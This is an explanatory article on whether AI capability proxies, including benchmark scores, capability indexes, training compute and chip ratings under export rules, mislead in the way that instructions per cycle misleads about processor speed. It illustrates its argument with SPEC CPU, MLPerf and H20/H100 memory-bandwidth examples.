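# Proxy metrics and application benchmarks: whether low-level measures of AI capability mislead as instructions per cycle does

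## Proxy metrics, application benchmarks and three kinds of error

A proxy metric is a quantity people use in place of the one they care about because it is easier to measure or already available. A well-studied example from computer engineering is instructions per cycle (IPC), the average number of instructions a processor completes per clock cycle. Computer users care how long their programs take to run, and IPC is a good guide to that in some circumstances and a bad one in others. Proxy metrics for AI capability include the rated speed of chips, the amount of computation used to train a model, the model's skill at predicting text, its exam scores and its results on software tests. Customers, forecasters and legislators rely on these figures to judge how capable an AI system is, so it matters whether the figures mislead as IPC does.

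IPC can mislead because a slower build of a program can have the higher IPC. In *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) built the 52 programs of a standard processor test suite with two versions of the same compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions, and ran both builds on the same Intel chip. With the older compiler, the chess program Stockfish had about twice the IPC but took about 2.4 times as long to finish, because most of the instructions it ran were ones that the newer build did without. Stockfish is an extreme case. For 43 of the 52 programs, the choice of compiler changed both IPC and the instruction count by less than 10 per cent.

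The AI counterpart would be a model that scores higher on a test but leaves its user with worse results. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives conditions under which this can happen. Suppose a person and an AI classify the same cases using much the same evidence. A person who treats the AI's opinion as independent confirmation counts the shared evidence twice. If the overlap is large enough (more than one half, when the paper's trust parameter is 1), a stronger AI gives the person more to double-count, and the accuracy of the final decisions can fall. This result comes from a mathematical model of users, but experiments do confirm that accuracy depends on the user as well as the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human–AI collaboration research, gives figures for one judgement task from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and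 Malone: the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. Using the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they still did worse than the AI alone.

### From component counts to results in the user's hands

The usual remedy for a misleading proxy is an application benchmark, a test that runs the work users want done and scores the result they care about. For a processor, that means timing the whole program. The proxy differs from the result because of an omitted factor, something that affects performance in use but that the proxy does not measure. In the Stockfish case, it is the number of instructions in the program, since running time is that number divided by IPC and by the clock rate. *Inappropriate Metrics*, a guide to common flaws in computing experiments, calls a proxy a "surrogate metric" and notes that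 padding a program with instructions that do nothing can raise its IPC without making it any faster.

Proxies and application benchmarks are better treated as parts of one scale, based on how close they are to actual use, than as two separate categories. Lecture notes from the University of Washington call cycles per instruction, the reciprocal of IPC, a "component metric, not a measure of performance". Clock speed is also a component metric, and dividing it by cycles per instruction gives instructions per second, which is one step closer to use. This step can reverse a ranking based on clock speed. In a worked example from the University of Vermont's *Basic performance metrics*, a 3 GHz processor that needs 2.0 cycles per instruction executes 1,500 million instructions per second, while a 2 GHz processor that needs 1.2 executes 1,667 million. Instructions per second is still a proxy, because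 an instruction may do more work on one design than on another.

AI measures fall on a similar scale, roughly in the order in which developers build a system. The lowest-level measure is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second, which manufacturers use to rate their chips. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is slightly higher on the scale, and some laws define which models they cover by it.

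Training has two stages. In pretraining, a developer adjusts a neural network to better predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns the base model into the finished model that customers receive. Its most important part is reinforcement learning, in which the developer reinforces whatever behaviour scores highly. Pretraining loss therefore belongs above training compute, because it reflects what the computation achieved, but below any test of the finished model.

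Those tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. (Application benchmarks fit this definition, but they are a minority of AI benchmarks.) Examinations compare the model's answers with a key. Software tests require a working change to a program, and tests of mathematics and computer security pose problems that can take an expert days. In many of these tests the model acts as an agent, working through a long series of steps, running commands and reading the results, instead of replying once. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls when it stops. The same model can do better in one scaffold than in another. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that tests agents on real freelance projects, has used a scaffold in which a second agent inspects each piece of work as a demanding client would and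 sends it back for repair. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, the Center thinks this loop is the reason extra spending produced better work.

Freelance projects of that kind are samples of paid work, and they rank near the top of the scale because human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Uplift, which is how much better people do with the AI than similar people do without it, ranks higher still. A test can be near this end of the scale and still be a proxy. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 18 models on 240 teamwork tasks and found that models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates, a difference that a general score omits. But the paper says that someone must still check whether the teamwork score predicts how much a model adds to other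 team tasks.

Benchmarks also saturate, which means that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, gives scores of 98 per cent on the fourth tier of FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 (finding one's way in unfamiliar environments) and 100 per cent on ExploitBench (security). A later model could be far stronger and gain almost nothing on any of the three. Partly for this reason, analysts combine many tests into a capability index, a single score fitted to a model's results on all of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and has no upper limit. An index can remain useful after some of its tests saturate, but it is no closer to measuring real work than the tests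 it combines.

### Level, size and order errors

A proxy can be wrong about use in several ways, and the differences matter for everything that follows. In a level error, the proxy suggests a higher or lower absolute performance than people find in use:

- On the test, a model completes 80 tasks in 100.
- In use, it completes 50 in 100.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) shows how easily a reader could make such an error. The researchers gave leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the output by the standard for its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work, even though the best two models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, which a reader could mistake for two-thirds of a job. The task set leans towards failure, since the researchers had taken out a chart-making task that one model could already do. In *How good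 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the full standard.

Level errors can arise only where a proxy's units seem to indicate something about performance in use, as a percentage of tasks does. An IPC of 2 or an ECI of 160 indicates nothing about use by itself. Epoch AI says that absolute values of its index are meaningless and that only comparisons between models are informative. For figures like these, the errors to look for are in the differences between values.

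In a size error, the proxy exaggerates or shrinks the difference between two systems:

- On the test, model A completes 80 tasks and model B 40.
- In use, A completes 50 and B 45.

Alameldeen and Wood (2006) found size errors in both directions when they simulated chips with eight processors and varied the cache, the fast memory close to the processors. For a web server, the largest cache made the system more than five times as fast, but IPC rose only about threefold. For a numerical program called mgrid, a smaller increase in cache made the system 68 per cent faster, while IPC rose by 92 per cent.

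In an order error, the proxy ranks two systems, or two versions of one system, the wrong way round:

- On the test, model A completes 80 tasks and model B 70.
- In use, A completes 50 and B 60.

Another program in the same simulations, fma3d, ran 13 per cent faster with the largest cache, although its IPC was 28 per cent worse. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an AI example. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI by 166 to 164, but trails by 164 to 167 on the software benchmarks alone. The general figure would mislead someone buying a model to write software, at least if the software benchmarks are the better guide to that work. Oddly, no data are missing, since the general index includes the software benchmarks, but the index does not account for the buyer's own mix of tasks.

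The words "overstates" and "understates" fit level and size errors, where a proxy can put an amount too high or too low, but not order errors. If a test ranks A above B but B does better in use, the test overrates A relative to B, which is the same as saying it underrates B relative to A. Even with level and size errors, we need to specify what the proxy overstates. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of proprietary models do. If so, the scores overstate the level of open models and therefore understate how far they lag behind proprietary ones.

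Which error does the most harm depends on the decision. For a buyer choosing among systems, order errors do the most harm. Size errors matter mainly when the better system costs more, and level errors may not matter at all. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried automated graders on its freelance projects, the graders overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, but put the models in roughly the right order. A customer could have trusted the graders to choose between the two, but their scores would have misled a company deciding how many projects to hand over to either model.

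A forecaster's position is closer to that company's. If real performance doubles every year, a proxy that overstates it threefold will make the forecast date of any milestone about nineteen months too early. Size errors between successive models are worse, because they distort the estimated rate of progress. Equal steps on an index need not mean equal steps in anything else. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", a measure by the evaluation group METR of how long a task models can complete. On that relation, a gain of ten points would mean a fourfold increase, with the second five points adding twice as much time as the first.

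Regulators typically set a threshold and impose duties on systems above it. A level error puts the threshold in the wrong place, so the rules cover harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. An order error has no effect when both systems are far above the threshold. It is serious when it places the weaker system above the threshold and the stronger one below, because the weaker system is then regulated and the stronger one is exempt.

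### Two claims about AI proxies

The comparison with IPC contains two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that AI proxies mislead because they omit factors, as IPC does. This is true in a trivial sense, since every proxy omits something. The claim is informative only if someone can name the omitted factor and show that it explains why the proxy misleads. For IPC, that factor is the number of instructions. An engineer can count them and calculate the running time exactly, but no such formula connects an examination score to a user's results.

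Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores have run ahead of AI's economic effects: test designers often calibrate their tests against earlier AI instead of against people, they often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to the test. Leaving out tasks that are hard to grade is an omission, like IPC's omission of the instruction count. Training to the test seems different, because the score loses its meaning when developers start to aim at it. With IPC, even this sort of manipulation works through the omitted factor, since the padded program raises IPC by inflating the instruction count. It is less clear whether manipulation of AI benchmarks also works through what they omit.

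The other claim is that the errors run systematically in one direction. Most people who hold it believe that AI scores overstate what the systems can do. The evidence on IPC does not support this, because Alameldeen and Wood found errors in both directions in a single set of simulations, so the claim needs evidence about AI. AI scores could plausibly err either way, since training to the test pushes scores above real ability, whereas saturation hides improvement and shrinks the score differences among the best models. Any count of cases has to separate level errors from size errors and leave out order errors, which have no direction. It also has to allow for which cases get reported, because researchers have much less to write about when a proxy predicts use well.

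## Instructions per cycle and the running time of programs

The running time of a program on one processor is the product of three quantities:

running time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

Multiplying the first two gives the number of clock cycles the program needs, and the third converts cycles into seconds. Suppose a program executes a trillion instructions at an IPC of 2, or half a cycle per instruction. It needs 500 billion cycles, which take about 167 seconds on a 3 GHz processor. Computer architects call this identity the iron law of processor performance. It is true by definition, so the third quantity can be calculated from the running time and the other two.

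IPC covers only the middle quantity. When two systems, A and B, run the same program, the speed-up of A over B is B's running time divided by A's:

speed-up = (instructions on B ÷ instructions on A) × (IPC of A ÷ IPC of B) × (clock rate of A ÷ clock rate of B)

IPC omits the instruction count and the clock rate, so the ratio of the IPCs equals the speed-up only when the ratios of those two factors are both 1 or cancel each other.

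Older speed ratings also cover only part of the identity. Clock rate leaves out the instruction count and IPC. Intel advertised its Pentium processors mainly by clock rate from about 1995 to 2005. In 2001 Apple responded with a demonstration, on a task it chose, in which an 867 MHz PowerPC G4 finished in 45 seconds and a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 took 82. Millions of instructions per second, or MIPS, leaves out only the instruction count, but that omission led engineers in the 1980s to joke that the letters stood for "Meaningless Indicator of Processor Speed".

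Architects rely on IPC mostly when they compare designs in simulation. A simulator runs several orders of magnitude slower than a real chip, so researchers can rarely simulate a whole program. Instead, they simulate part of it on the existing design and on the proposed one, then compare the IPCs. The clock rate is easy to hold fixed because it is a setting in the simulator, but the instruction count is harder to guarantee. Alameldeen and Wood point out that most studies assume it stays the same, which is generally safe for the complete run of a program that executes as a single sequence of steps on one processor, with little help from the operating system.

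### Changes of compiler

The assumption can fail when someone recompiles the program. In the Stockfish example from Lin and colleagues, the GCC 15 build executed 20.8 per cent as many instructions as the GCC 13 build, at 50.1 per cent of the IPC. If the clock rate did not change, the identity gives a running time of 0.208 ÷ 0.501, or 41.5 per cent of the original, and the measured figure was 42.0 per cent. IPC therefore ranks the two builds in the wrong order, almost entirely because it leaves out the change in instruction count.

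The same change of compiler had a different effect on graph500, a program that searches a large graph. Its instruction count changed by no more than 0.3 per cent, and its IPC fell to 79 per cent of the original. The lower IPC alone would increase running time by 26 per cent, which is the increase Lin and colleagues measured.

Stockfish and graph500 are two of the nine programs whose instruction count or IPC changed by more than 10 per cent. IPC moved in the wrong direction for five of the nine, although the running time of three of those changed by less than 4 per cent. It understated the gain for two more and overstated it for one, a program for matching protein sequences that ran 72 per cent faster while its IPC rose 87 per cent. It was right only for graph500. For the other 43 programs, relying on IPC would have given an error of about 10 per cent at most.

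A compiler can reduce the instruction count without reducing the work by using vector instructions, each of which applies an operation to several numbers at once. Hager, in *Why IPC (or CPI) is not a good performance metric*, calculates the effect for a loop that adds two very long lists of numbers. The memory can supply data for about 3.4 billion additions a second, and this limit sets the speed with or without vector instructions. With them, 32 additions take 19 instructions, and a 2 GHz chip has a total IPC of about 1. Without them, each addition takes 7 instructions, and the IPC is about 12. The two versions finish at the same time despite the twelvefold difference in IPC, which is an extreme size error. Vector instructions probably explain much of Stockfish's change too, since the program evaluates chess positions with a small neural network, whose arithmetic suits such instructions.

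Some published conclusions rest on IPC alone. Hager describes a 2014 paper by Rane and Browne that recommended splitting a loop that reads ten lists into two loops that read five each. They based this on a fall of more than half in cycles per instruction and gave no running times. When Hager timed both versions, the original loop was about 17 per cent faster, because the split version must write its partial sums to memory and read them back. He used a slightly newer chip and different compiler versions, and he did not see the reported fall in cycles per instruction, so his test does not settle what happened in theirs.

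### Programs that share several processors

On a chip with several processors, a program's instruction count can change even when nobody recompiles it. Programs for such chips divide their work among threads, sequences of instructions that run side by side. When two threads need the same data, a lock ensures that only one of them uses it at a time. A thread waiting for a spin lock runs a short loop that repeatedly checks whether the lock is free. A processor with no thread to run executes the operating system's idle loop. The instructions in these loops complete quickly, so they raise IPC without bringing the program any closer to finishing.

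The number of instructions a program executes depends on small differences in timing. If a larger cache lets one thread find its data sooner, that thread may reach a lock ahead of another. The operating system then schedules the threads in a different order, and the program follows a different path. A change to the hardware can therefore alter both the number of instructions and the speed at which the processors execute them.

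Alameldeen and Wood simulated eight-processor chips to measure how far this distorts IPC. They used eight workloads: a database, a Java business server called jbb, the web servers apache and zeus, and four scientific programs. They took cycles per transaction as the true measure of performance, or cycles per pass through the main loop for the scientific programs. They averaged several simulations for each result because chance variations in timing make any single one unreliable.

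In their main experiment, they increased the shared cache in steps from 256 kilobytes to 16 megabytes. The table shows four of the workloads, with speeds relative to those with the smallest cache. Because the clock rate was fixed, the identity also gives the change in the number of instructions executed for the same work.

| Workload | Cache | Speed-up by IPC | Actual speed-up | Instructions for the same work | Error |
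|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jbb | all sizes | almost equal to actual | – | almost unchanged | none |
| apache | 16 MB | about 3 | more than 5 | at least 40% fewer, roughly | size error, gain understated |
| mgrid | 2 MB | 1.92 | 1.68 | 14% more | size error, gain overstated |
| fma3d | 16 MB | 0.72 | 1.13 | 36% fewer | order error |

Of the remaining workloads, one scientific program behaved like jbb, and zeus, the database and another scientific program behaved like apache. IPC was accurate for two of the eight workloads, understated the gain for four, overstated it for one and reversed it for one.

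The error in IPC depends on which part of the chip changes as well as on the program, so knowing how IPC errs on each program is not enough to correct for it. When Alameldeen and Wood enlarged the structures that let a processor work on many instructions at once, fma3d ran about 50 per cent faster, but its IPC more than doubled. IPC therefore overstated the gain, whereas with a larger cache it had produced an order error for the same program. For mgrid, IPC overstated the gain from a larger cache but wrongly indicated that a larger branch predictor (the circuit that guesses which instructions will come next) was harmful. In a third experiment, they added hardware that fetches data before the program requests it, on chips with between one and sixteen processors. IPC overstated the benefit in most cases, and the error generally grew with the number of processors. For zeus on sixteen processors,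 IPC led to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

Other researchers had tried to correct IPC by leaving useless instructions out of the count. Some studies ignored the operating system, but it accounts for 87 per cent of the instructions in apache. Idle time took up less than 5 per cent of the running time in the basic configuration, so excluding it could not remove the mismatch between IPC and running time. Replaying a recording of one run on every design keeps the instruction count constant, but it also prevents the threads from responding to the new hardware, which is often the effect under study. Alameldeen and Wood recommend measuring time per unit of work instead, where the unit is a transaction, a request or one pass through a loop. This measure is proportional to running time as long as the chosen unit is typical of the whole program.

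### Clock rates, and what IPC is still good for

Computer makers also used IPC to argue about whose design had the better future. Mashey (1993), in *Instructions Per Clock (IPC), SPECint/Mhz .. not so useful*, explains their reasoning. One maker might have the highest clock rate because it had adopted a newer manufacturing process first. The others would soon adopt it too, so a comparison that ignored clock rates would reveal the lasting differences between designs. Usually only the makers had the tools to count instructions, so everyone else divided a benchmark score by the clock rate. For one well-known processor, the MIPS R3000, the result was close to the true IPC.

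The argument depends on makers reaching similar clock rates over time. According to Mashey, this was roughly true in 1987, when most of the newer designs ran at about 16 MHz and the fastest common rival at 25 MHz. By 1993 clock rates ranged from 50 MHz for Sun's SuperSPARC to 200 MHz for Digital's Alpha. Manufacturing was reasonably comparable, so the gap came from design. Designers can make each cycle do more work, but signals then travel further through the circuits and the clock has to run more slowly. They can instead divide the same work into shorter steps and run the clock faster. Two chips designed in these different ways may be equally fast even though one has a much higher IPC.

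The SuperSPARC was Mashey's main example, because Sun had been claiming to lead the industry in work per clock cycle. The chip could perform two additions, one depending on the other, in one 20-nanosecond cycle, so its circuits had to add in 10 nanoseconds, as a 100 MHz chip's would. Counted as a 100 MHz chip, it had about the same score per megahertz as the Alpha and the R4400, another fast-clock design. Mashey worked for Silicon Graphics, which competed with Sun, but his point about circuit timing does not depend on who made it. The problem is worse than a metric simply leaving out clock speed, because the designer can raise work per cycle by giving up some clock speed.

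In a current example, Lin and colleagues measured an average IPC of 3.32 for an Arm server chip and 2.40 for an Intel chip on the suite's integer programs (compilers, databases, games and similar software), a lead of 38 per cent for Arm. But the Arm chip's maximum clock rate is 2.8 GHz and the Intel chip's is 3.8 GHz. Since their instruction counts were almost equal, the Arm chip would be only about 1 per cent faster if both ran at their maximum clock rates. On scientific programs, the Arm chip's IPC was 61 per cent higher, but it needed 25 per cent more instructions for the same work, so by the same calculation it would be about 5 per cent slower. Clock rates vary under load, so differences this small could go either way, but most of the lead in IPC clearly disappears.

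Hager accepts IPC for comparing processors that run the same binary (the same compiled program), since the instruction count then stays fixed. The clock rates must also be equal, or the comparison must allow for them. Using the same binary is realistic for someone who buys compiled software and runs it on whatever machine is available, but not in scientific computing, where users at least recompile their programs for every new chip.

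The other use of IPC is diagnosis. Gregg (2017), in *CPU Utilization is Wrong*, observes that CPU utilization counts the time a processor spends waiting for memory as busy time, and IPC helps to distinguish that waiting from work. In one of his examples, a server had an IPC of 0.78 on processors that could complete four instructions per cycle, so they were running at about a fifth of their top rate. Gregg's rule of thumb is that an IPC below 1 probably means the program is waiting for memory, and the engineer should reduce memory traffic. If the IPC is above 1, the engineer should look for instructions to eliminate. Gregg says he made up the threshold from experience, and he advises readers to measure their own.

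Lin and colleagues' results agree with the rule at the low end. The program with the lowest IPC in the suite, a model of the sun's magnetic field at 0.35, lost 70 per cent of its capacity to waiting for memory. At the high end, Gregg himself warns that spin locks produce a high IPC while the program makes no progress. A misleading IPC does less damage in diagnosis than in a comparison, because the engineer uses it only to decide what to try first and can then time the result. Becker and Chakraborty (2018), in *Measuring Software Performance on Linux*, consider IPC too specific to each program to help in judging software, though they note that people often use it as a first indicator.

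### Errors in application benchmarks

Timing the complete program avoids all of these errors for that program. The programs timed usually come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that includes Intel, AMD and IBM and publishes the SPEC CPU suites. But a buyer normally runs other software, or another version of the same software, so even a correct running time can mislead.

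Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU*, describe how the consortium assembled the 2026 suite. It preferred real applications with many users to small programs written as tests, so that a chip or compiler that does well on the suite should also do well in use. It then altered the applications so that each would run on any processor and do the same amount of work every time. The developers made the random numbers the same in every run, removed most reading and writing of files, and replaced code that programmers had written by hand for particular processors. They also switched off one phase of gmsh, a program that divides shapes into small elements for engineering calculations, because the number of repetitions in that phase could vary by 30 per cent between systems.

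These changes make the comparison fair but less realistic. Al-Otoom and Madhav (2026), in *Adaptation Fidelity of SPEC CPU®2026*, timed 23 of the programs against the originals on an Arm server chip. For 16 of the 23, the SPEC version's speed was within 10 per cent of the original's. The full range ran from 62 per cent of the original speed for Stockfish to 144 per cent for the database SQLite. Other differences appeared when 192 copies ran at once. The Othello program ntest ran 71 per cent faster in SPEC's version, mainly because the original sends its output to the system after every character, which hardly matters to a player who analyses one board at a time.

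The gap for Stockfish comes from its neural network, where SPEC had removed instructions specific to each type of processor. Stockfish's developers write those instructions by hand, so in the compiler example, some of GCC 15's gain on the SPEC version may be speed that ordinary users already had. SPEC dropped a few candidates because they lost too much realism. One was llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary processors. Without its processor-specific code, it spent 95 per cent of its time in a single inefficient loop.

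Compiler writers can also tune their compilers for a known set of programs. In early 2024, SPEC attached a notice to more than 2,600 results from its previous suite, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. The notice on one results page, for a server with two Intel chips (SPEC, 2022), states that Intel's compiler had sped up one program, xalancbmk, by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". SPEC left the old results in its database but refused to publish any more that used the technique.

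The program, which converts documents from one format to another, did finish sooner. SPEC objected that the technique had "narrow applicability", so a customer with other software would see little or none of the gain. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* reports an estimate by Michael Larabel of the website Phoronix that the technique raised the overall integer score by about 9 per cent in the speed tests and about 4 per cent in the throughput tests. The throughput score is a geometric mean of ten programs, so a 4 per cent rise implies that xalancbmk alone ran nearly 50 per cent faster.

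ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares an affected result with one for a newer Intel chip that has almost the same cores and a higher clock rate. The newer chip's testers used a later compiler without the technique. The newer chip was faster on nine of the ten programs but slower on xalancbmk, so on that program the application benchmark itself put the two chips in the wrong order.

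For the 2026 suite, SPEC tried to make such tuning less worthwhile. Madhav and colleagues report that it increased the number of programs from 43 to 52, which reduces the weight of each. More programs now run on several inputs, so a trick that suits one input may fail on the rest. SPEC also avoided programs that spend most of their time in a few functions, since those are the easiest to tune for.

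Simulating one program from the suite in full would take weeks to months, so researchers who design new chips usually simulate samples of it instead. The most common tool, SimPoint, divides a run into intervals of 100 million instructions and groups the intervals that execute similar code. It picks one interval from each group and weights it by the group's share of the run. Lin and colleagues tested SimPoint with 90 inputs to 26 programs on a real chip, where they could measure every interval and compare SimPoint's estimate with the full run.

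For 64 of the 90 inputs, SimPoint's estimate of cycles per instruction was within 2 per cent of the true value. The worst estimate, for a program that translates text, was 43 per cent too high, which would make the predicted running time 43 per cent too long. These are level errors, and they had no consistent direction. Among the 26 inputs with errors of 2 per cent or more, SimPoint made the program appear too slow in 11 and too fast in 15.

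The errors arise because the same code can run at very different speeds, and SimPoint takes account only of which code ran. On one input to a compiler in the suite, the slowest stretches took about 20 per cent of the time but contained only 0.7 per cent of the instructions. SimPoint weights its samples by instructions, so its estimate can easily be wrong for a fifth of the running time. When Lin and colleagues kept SimPoint's groups but chose the interval closest to each group's measured average, every estimate had an error of at most 2.6 per cent. Chip designers cannot use this method, because it requires the full measurement that sampling is meant to replace.

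An accurate estimate may also be due to luck. SimPoint starts from random numbers, and for one input to a colour-management program its default run was within 0.1 per cent of the true value, while five other random starts gave errors from −12 to +46 per cent. Lin and colleagues advise researchers to repeat the sampling with several starts and report the range, except for inputs that run at a steady speed. All 38 such inputs had errors below 1 per cent, and a researcher can identify them by running the program once on an existing chip and recording its IPC every 10 milliseconds.

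## Operation counts in law: chip ratings and training compute

Governments rate AI chips by peak operations per second, the number of additions and multiplications a chip would perform each second if all its arithmetic units were busy in every clock cycle. This figure comes from the chip's design alone, whereas an IPC figure comes from running a program. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 540,000 operations on 16-bit numbers per cycle, or 989 trillion per second at 1.83 GHz. No program can exceed this rate, and most stay far below it.

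United States export controls turn the peak rate into a rating called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same rating at either length. Makers sometimes advertise a doubled speed that relies on skipping zeros, but the rules use the speed without skipping.

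The first version of these controls, in October 2022, covered only chips that had both a TPP of 4,800 or more and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800 for Chinese customers, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. A year later the government dropped the condition about links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also set lower limits for chips with a high TPP for their area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip with its ratio of TPP to area.

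### The H20 and the H100

Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic capacity but not its memory, and memory often determines how fast a chip can generate text. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory, and it performs about two operations with each weight. Because it must also finish each token before starting the next, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data when there is a single user. Operation counts omit memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

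Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers that fill 70 GB, and uses all of them for every token. For one user, the upper limit on tokens per second is the memory bandwidth divided by 70 GB. The table applies this formula to the specifications in Nvidia's data sheets.

| | H20 | H100 | H100 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 6.7 |
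| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 0.83 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 0.84 |
| Limit for one user | 57 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s | 0.84 |
| Limit set by arithmetic | 2,114 tokens/s | 14,136 tokens/s | 6.7 |

TPP ranks the two chips in the wrong order here. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its maximum token rate for one user is 19 per cent higher. At 48 tokens per second, the H100 uses about a third of one per cent of its peak arithmetic speed.

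Companies that run models for the public usually serve many users in a batch. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch, so total output rises with the number of users until the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The H20 reaches that limit at about 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at 45 users and keeps gaining until about 295, when it produces 6.7 times as much text as the H20. Its rating is also 6.7 times as high.

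This calculation leaves out the memory that each conversation needs. A model stores intermediate results for all the text so far, and in Meta's Llama 2 70B these take up about 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. With the weights loaded, a single H100 has room for 7 such conversations and an H20 has room for 19. The H100 therefore cannot serve the 45 users it needs to overtake the H20, and it produces at most about 300 tokens per second in total, compared with about 800 for the H20. Operators can avoid this problem by spreading the model over several chips, which leaves more memory on each for conversations and lets the H100 benefit from its faster arithmetic.

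The speed of reading a prompt depends mainly on arithmetic speed, because the chip has all the tokens from the start and can process them together. A prompt of 4,000 tokens takes at least 0.3 seconds on the H100 and 1.9 seconds on the H20. Training also processes many tokens at once, so TPP is a much better guide to it. Meta reported that when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, each chip averaged about 400 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The H20's peak is 148 trillion.

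Whether TPP misled the US government therefore depends on what the controls were for. If the aim was only to slow the training of large models, the H20's low rating was roughly right. If the aim was also to limit how many people or agents could use a model, the rating exempted a chip that was competitive at running models. This second aim has become more important now that models write long chains of reasoning before answering.

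The government later added memory to its rules. In December 2024 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but the restriction mostly didn't cover memory already packaged with a processor. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth for links to other chips, or a combination of the two. A few months later it agreed to let sales resume. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Neither limit covers the amount of memory a chip has, which is what gave the H20 its lead in the example of long conversations.

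### Speed in real training runs and MLPerf

Meta's 400 trillion operations per second came to 41 per cent of the H100's peak, and the share ranged from 38 to 43 per cent across the configurations it reported. Google reported 46 per cent for its PaLM model in 2022 and calculated 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3. The rest of the time goes on moving data between chips, waiting for memory and similar delays. The relationship resembles the iron law for processors:

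training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak rate × share of peak achieved)

Peak speed always overstates actual performance because it is a ceiling. A buyer who knows what share of its peak a chip usually reaches can correct for this, but each kind of work needs its own correction. An H100 reaches about 40 per cent of its peak in a well-run training job and less than 1 per cent when it generates text for one user.

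MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures whole workloads instead. Its training result is the time a system takes to train a given model to a fixed standard of quality. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson et al., 2020) explains why examples processed per second would not be enough. An engineer can raise that rate by increasing the batch, the number of examples processed before each adjustment of the weights, but the model may then need more examples in total. For one image classifier, increasing the batch from about 4,000 to 16,000 images raised the number of passes through the data from 64 to more than 80, and the computation by about 30 per cent. Extra passes can offset a higher processing rate, just as extra instructions can offset a higher IPC.

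For text generation, MLPerf measures tokens per second, and one version of the test also sets limits on response times. Its results confirm that memory affects performance. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but 43 per cent more memory bandwidth and 76 per cent more memory. In the 2024 results for Llama 2 70B, a system with eight H200s produced about 31,000 tokens per second, against about 22,000 for eight H100s. Nvidia attributed up to 14 per cent of the H200's performance to special cooling. Allowing for that, the H200 system was still roughly a quarter faster, although the two chips have the same rating under the export rules.

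As with SPEC's suites, manufacturers can tune for MLPerf's tests, and a customer with another model or longer conversations may see a different performance gap. MLPerf would also be awkward to use in export law, because officials need to classify a chip before anyone has optimised software for it. They can calculate TPP from the design on the day the maker announces the chip.

### What the compute thresholds trigger

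Laws on AI models count the operations used in training, regardless of which chips performed them. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token of training text: two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At the speed Meta reported, its 16,384 chips would take about 67 days to perform that many operations and 177 days to perform 10^26.

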